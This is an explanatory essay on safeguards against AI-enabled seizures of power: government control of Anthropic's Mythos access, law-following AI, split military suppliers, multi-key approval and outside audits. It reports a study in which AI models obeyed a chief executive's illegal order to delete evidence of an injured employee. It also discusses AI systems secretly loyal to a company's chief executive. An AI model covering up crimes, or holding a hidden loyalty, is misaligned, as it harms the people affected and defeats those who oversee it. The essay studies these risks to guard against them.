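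At the end of April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed giving about 70 more companies access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Officials had security concerns and worried that Anthropic did not have enough computers to serve more customers without hindering the government's own use, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports. The White House's reasons were therefore about protecting the executive's own access to the model as well as keeping outsiders away from it.

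On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of working with its partners, the security industry and the government. Ten days later, the government took that decision away from Anthropic.

### When the government decides

On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

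Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen uncovered only minor flaws that other public models could also find. A company is likely to play down a problem that has just led to the suspension of its best product, but the government published no reason that outsiders could check against this account.

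*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government then let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

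The episode shows that the government can restrain an AI company within hours. The executive also gained from doing so, because for several days federal agencies had a model that the public did not, and officials decided who else could have it. A president who wanted exclusive access could use the same power and give the same explanation.

Early government access to AI models raises a similar problem. An executive order that Trump signed in June asks companies to let the government see advanced models a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Anthropic has promised to provide this access. Officials could use the month to find dangerous flaws, but the executive branch would also have the model before Congress, the courts and most of the public. A month's lead may not matter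 much now, but it would if automated research made progress much faster.

Giving the same access to somebody outside the executive would keep most of the benefit and remove much of the risk. Forethought recommends building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Such a law could require officials to give their reasons to a judge within days. It would also need to give the judge access to people who could assess those reasons.

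### AI that puts the law first

Another approach is to restrain whoever gives the orders, whether in a company or the state. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in important jobs should serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. An agent without this limit, which the paper calls an "AI henchman", obeys the law only when breaking it would harm its boss.

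One argument is that existing law restrains officials partly by threatening them with personal penalties, which would not work on an AI. A prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine can face a lawsuit. If an AI warden does the same thing, the prisoner may have nobody to sue. The AI is not a legal person, the state may be immune, and the staff who withheld the medicine did not know the note was false.

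O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the government to test AI agents before giving them sensitive work and to reject those that fail. They prefer the law to a company's own values because elected legislatures make it and courts can settle disputes about what it means.

Companies can already train some of this behaviour into their models, but many have not. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) put 16 models in charge of monitoring messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm and told them to protect profits and obey the chief executive. An employee who had found evidence of fraud wrote that he was stuck and bleeding in the basement, and the chief executive then told the AI to delete the employee's messages.

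The models obeyed the illegal order in 105 of 160 runs, but four models never did. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the man in all ten of its runs, whereas the company's older GPT-4.1 deleted the evidence in all ten. There was only one scenario, and some models may have recognised it as a test. Rivasseau ran it in January 2026, so the results may not apply to newer models. The results still show that two models from the same company can respond to an illegal order in opposite ways.

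It is easier for an AI to refuse to hide a murder than to judge a constitutional crisis. If the president and the legislature each say that the other is acting illegally, a law-following AI army has to decide whom to believe. If it defers to the president's lawyers, it barely restrains him, and if it waits for the supreme court, he may have won by the time the court rules. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion that military AI could stay out of such a crisis and leave it to human soldiers, but that would work only if there were still enough of them to affect the outcome.

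The law also gives little protection against a ruler who can change it. In Zhu's data, all ten attempts to remove term limits succeeded, and a law-following AI would normally have helped to administer the longer terms. Such an AI would be much better at stopping sudden self-coups than lawful backsliding. In China, where the courts answer to the party, an AI that obeyed the law would do little to restrain the party's leader.

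Existing laws may also fail to cover what AI makes possible. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful when AI does them at superhuman speed or scale. For example, a police officer can watch one person in a public square with little effect on anyone's freedom. An AI system that watched everyone in every square could do much more harm to freedom, yet it might not break any law written for human police.

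### Dividing the force

Rulers have long divided their armed forces so that no commander can seize power alone. In 1999 the RAND analyst James Quinlivan described how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did this. Their rulers gave sensitive posts to relatives or members of trusted communities, set up a second army beside the regular one, and had several security agencies watch the army and one another. Political scientists call such methods coup-proofing.

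The political scientist Erica De Bruin later studied security forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. Coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who had a presidential guard, militia or similar counterweight to the army. But these forces did not seem to reduce the number of attempts, and creating a new one could provoke a coup by angering army officers. De Bruin also warns that a coup can turn into a civil war when both sides have soldiers.

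Capozza's theory predicts fewer attempts but about the same success rate, and De Bruin's findings are nearly the opposite. Perhaps plotters cannot tell in advance whether the presidential guard will fight.

Coup-proofing guards against military officers while strengthening the ruler. Rival armed forces restrain each other's officers, but they all answer to the ruler. They could restrain him too only if some of them answered to somebody else.

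Forethought applies a similar idea to machines, recommending that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Suppose each supplier's systems have a 5% chance of being secretly loyal to that supplier's chief executive. An army that buys everything from one supplier has a 5% chance of losing all its machines. If it buys equally from three, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing at least two-thirds of them falls to about 0.7%, but the chance of losing at least a third rises to about 14%. A third of an army could be enough for a coup if the rest stayed out of it, so the other machines would need orders to intervene.

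The three risks would not be independent if all the suppliers had adapted the same underlying model. Machines that cannot easily work together would also fight less effectively, as divided human armies often do.

Having several suppliers protects the state from a disloyal company, but it also weakens any company that refuses a president's demands, as Anthropic found when the Pentagon turned to OpenAI.

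### A second signature

An army could also require two or more people to approve an order. In the United States, for example, no officer can launch a nuclear missile alone. This rule protects the country from a rogue officer, but it doesn't constrain the president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

A second approval can restrain a head of state only if it comes from somebody he cannot dismiss, such as the leader of the legislature. Machines could enforce this requirement better than people do. Yoon failed to consult his whole cabinet and falsified the paperwork, but his soldiers still went to the National Assembly. A drone that needed digital keys from several ministers would have stayed on the ground until it had every key. But an engineer might be able to remove that requirement, so several people would also have to approve software changes.

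The main drawback is delay. An enemy might attack too quickly for anyone to collect the keys, or kill the people who held them. A country could limit the rule to operations on its own territory, where an extra hour is usually less dangerous. A president would then have a reason to claim that protesters were foreign agents, but he would have to persuade the other keyholders.

### Letting outsiders look

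Most of the promises that companies have actually made concern audits. On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight:

- The company monitors what its models can do, whether they are aligned, and whether they hack into systems in unintended ways.
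- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. It does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. A company that ignored it might suffer bad publicity, and the companies may eventually agree on standards that legislators could turn into law. For now, nobody can enforce the accord, and it places no limits on the president who signed it.

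An attempt at capture might go undetected even with full compliance. The accord mostly covers models that behave dangerously, and an auditor could confirm that every alarm works without checking who can switch them off. The board committee may not be able to do much to stop an attempt either. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace its directors, and OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023 but couldn't keep him out.

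Anthropic and OpenAI have gone somewhat further. Amodei committed Anthropic in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company can question staff and notice what a written report leaves out. But a company that admits them voluntarily can also ask them to leave, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's report. The evaluators would also be insiders, and somebody might bribe or threaten them to misuse their access.

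Illinois has an audit law, which companies cannot abandon as easily as a pledge because they are legally bound by it. Its value depends on whether the state can find auditors able to spot hidden problems and can punish companies that keep them out. Congress could also override the law. And Illinois would not learn what the president was doing with AI companies' models by auditing the companies.

### Who could remove the safeguards?

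Each of these measures has a weak point, usually someone who can undo it or an overseer who may not understand what they are looking at.

| Measure | Whom it mainly restrains | Who could undo it | Need for skilled overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Outside groups | The company, or a thief | High, to keep thieves out |
| Government access before release | Company leaders | The executive, by not using it | High |
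| Law-following AI | Anyone who gives it orders | Anyone who can retrain it | High |
| Several military suppliers | Company leaders | The head of state, over years of purchases | Moderate |
| Approval by several officials | The head of state, if they are independent | The head of state, if he can replace them or change the software | Low for the approvals, high for the software |
| Outside audits | Company leaders | The company, unless the law requires them | High |

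The need for skill is a serious problem if rulers prefer mediocre subordinates. A frightened president might put loyal but unqualified people in charge of inspecting AI companies, and a chief executive could more easily hide a secret loyalty from them. Poor overseers can also restrain a company on mistaken grounds, as Judge Lin found the Pentagon had done to Anthropic. Requiring approval from several officials is less vulnerable to incompetence, since a legislator does not need to understand a drone's software to refuse to let it fly over the capital.

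Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It argues that safeguards would still help, because removing some of them requires other people's consent, and because a leader may never consider a coup unless he sees a clear opportunity. It adds that even powerful people should want strong protections if they don't know who will end up in control. That argument should persuade a chief executive whose company is one of five with similar models, but it is much less likely to persuade one who is far ahead, so governments and companies would have to agree on the rules before anyone had such a lead.

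Removing a safeguard can also warn people. If a president dismissed an official who held one of the keys, the dismissal would become common knowledge among generals and legislators, making it easier for them to resist together. Retraining a law-following model would give no such warning, so someone outside the company and beyond the president's control would have to keep testing the copies in use and be free to publish the results.
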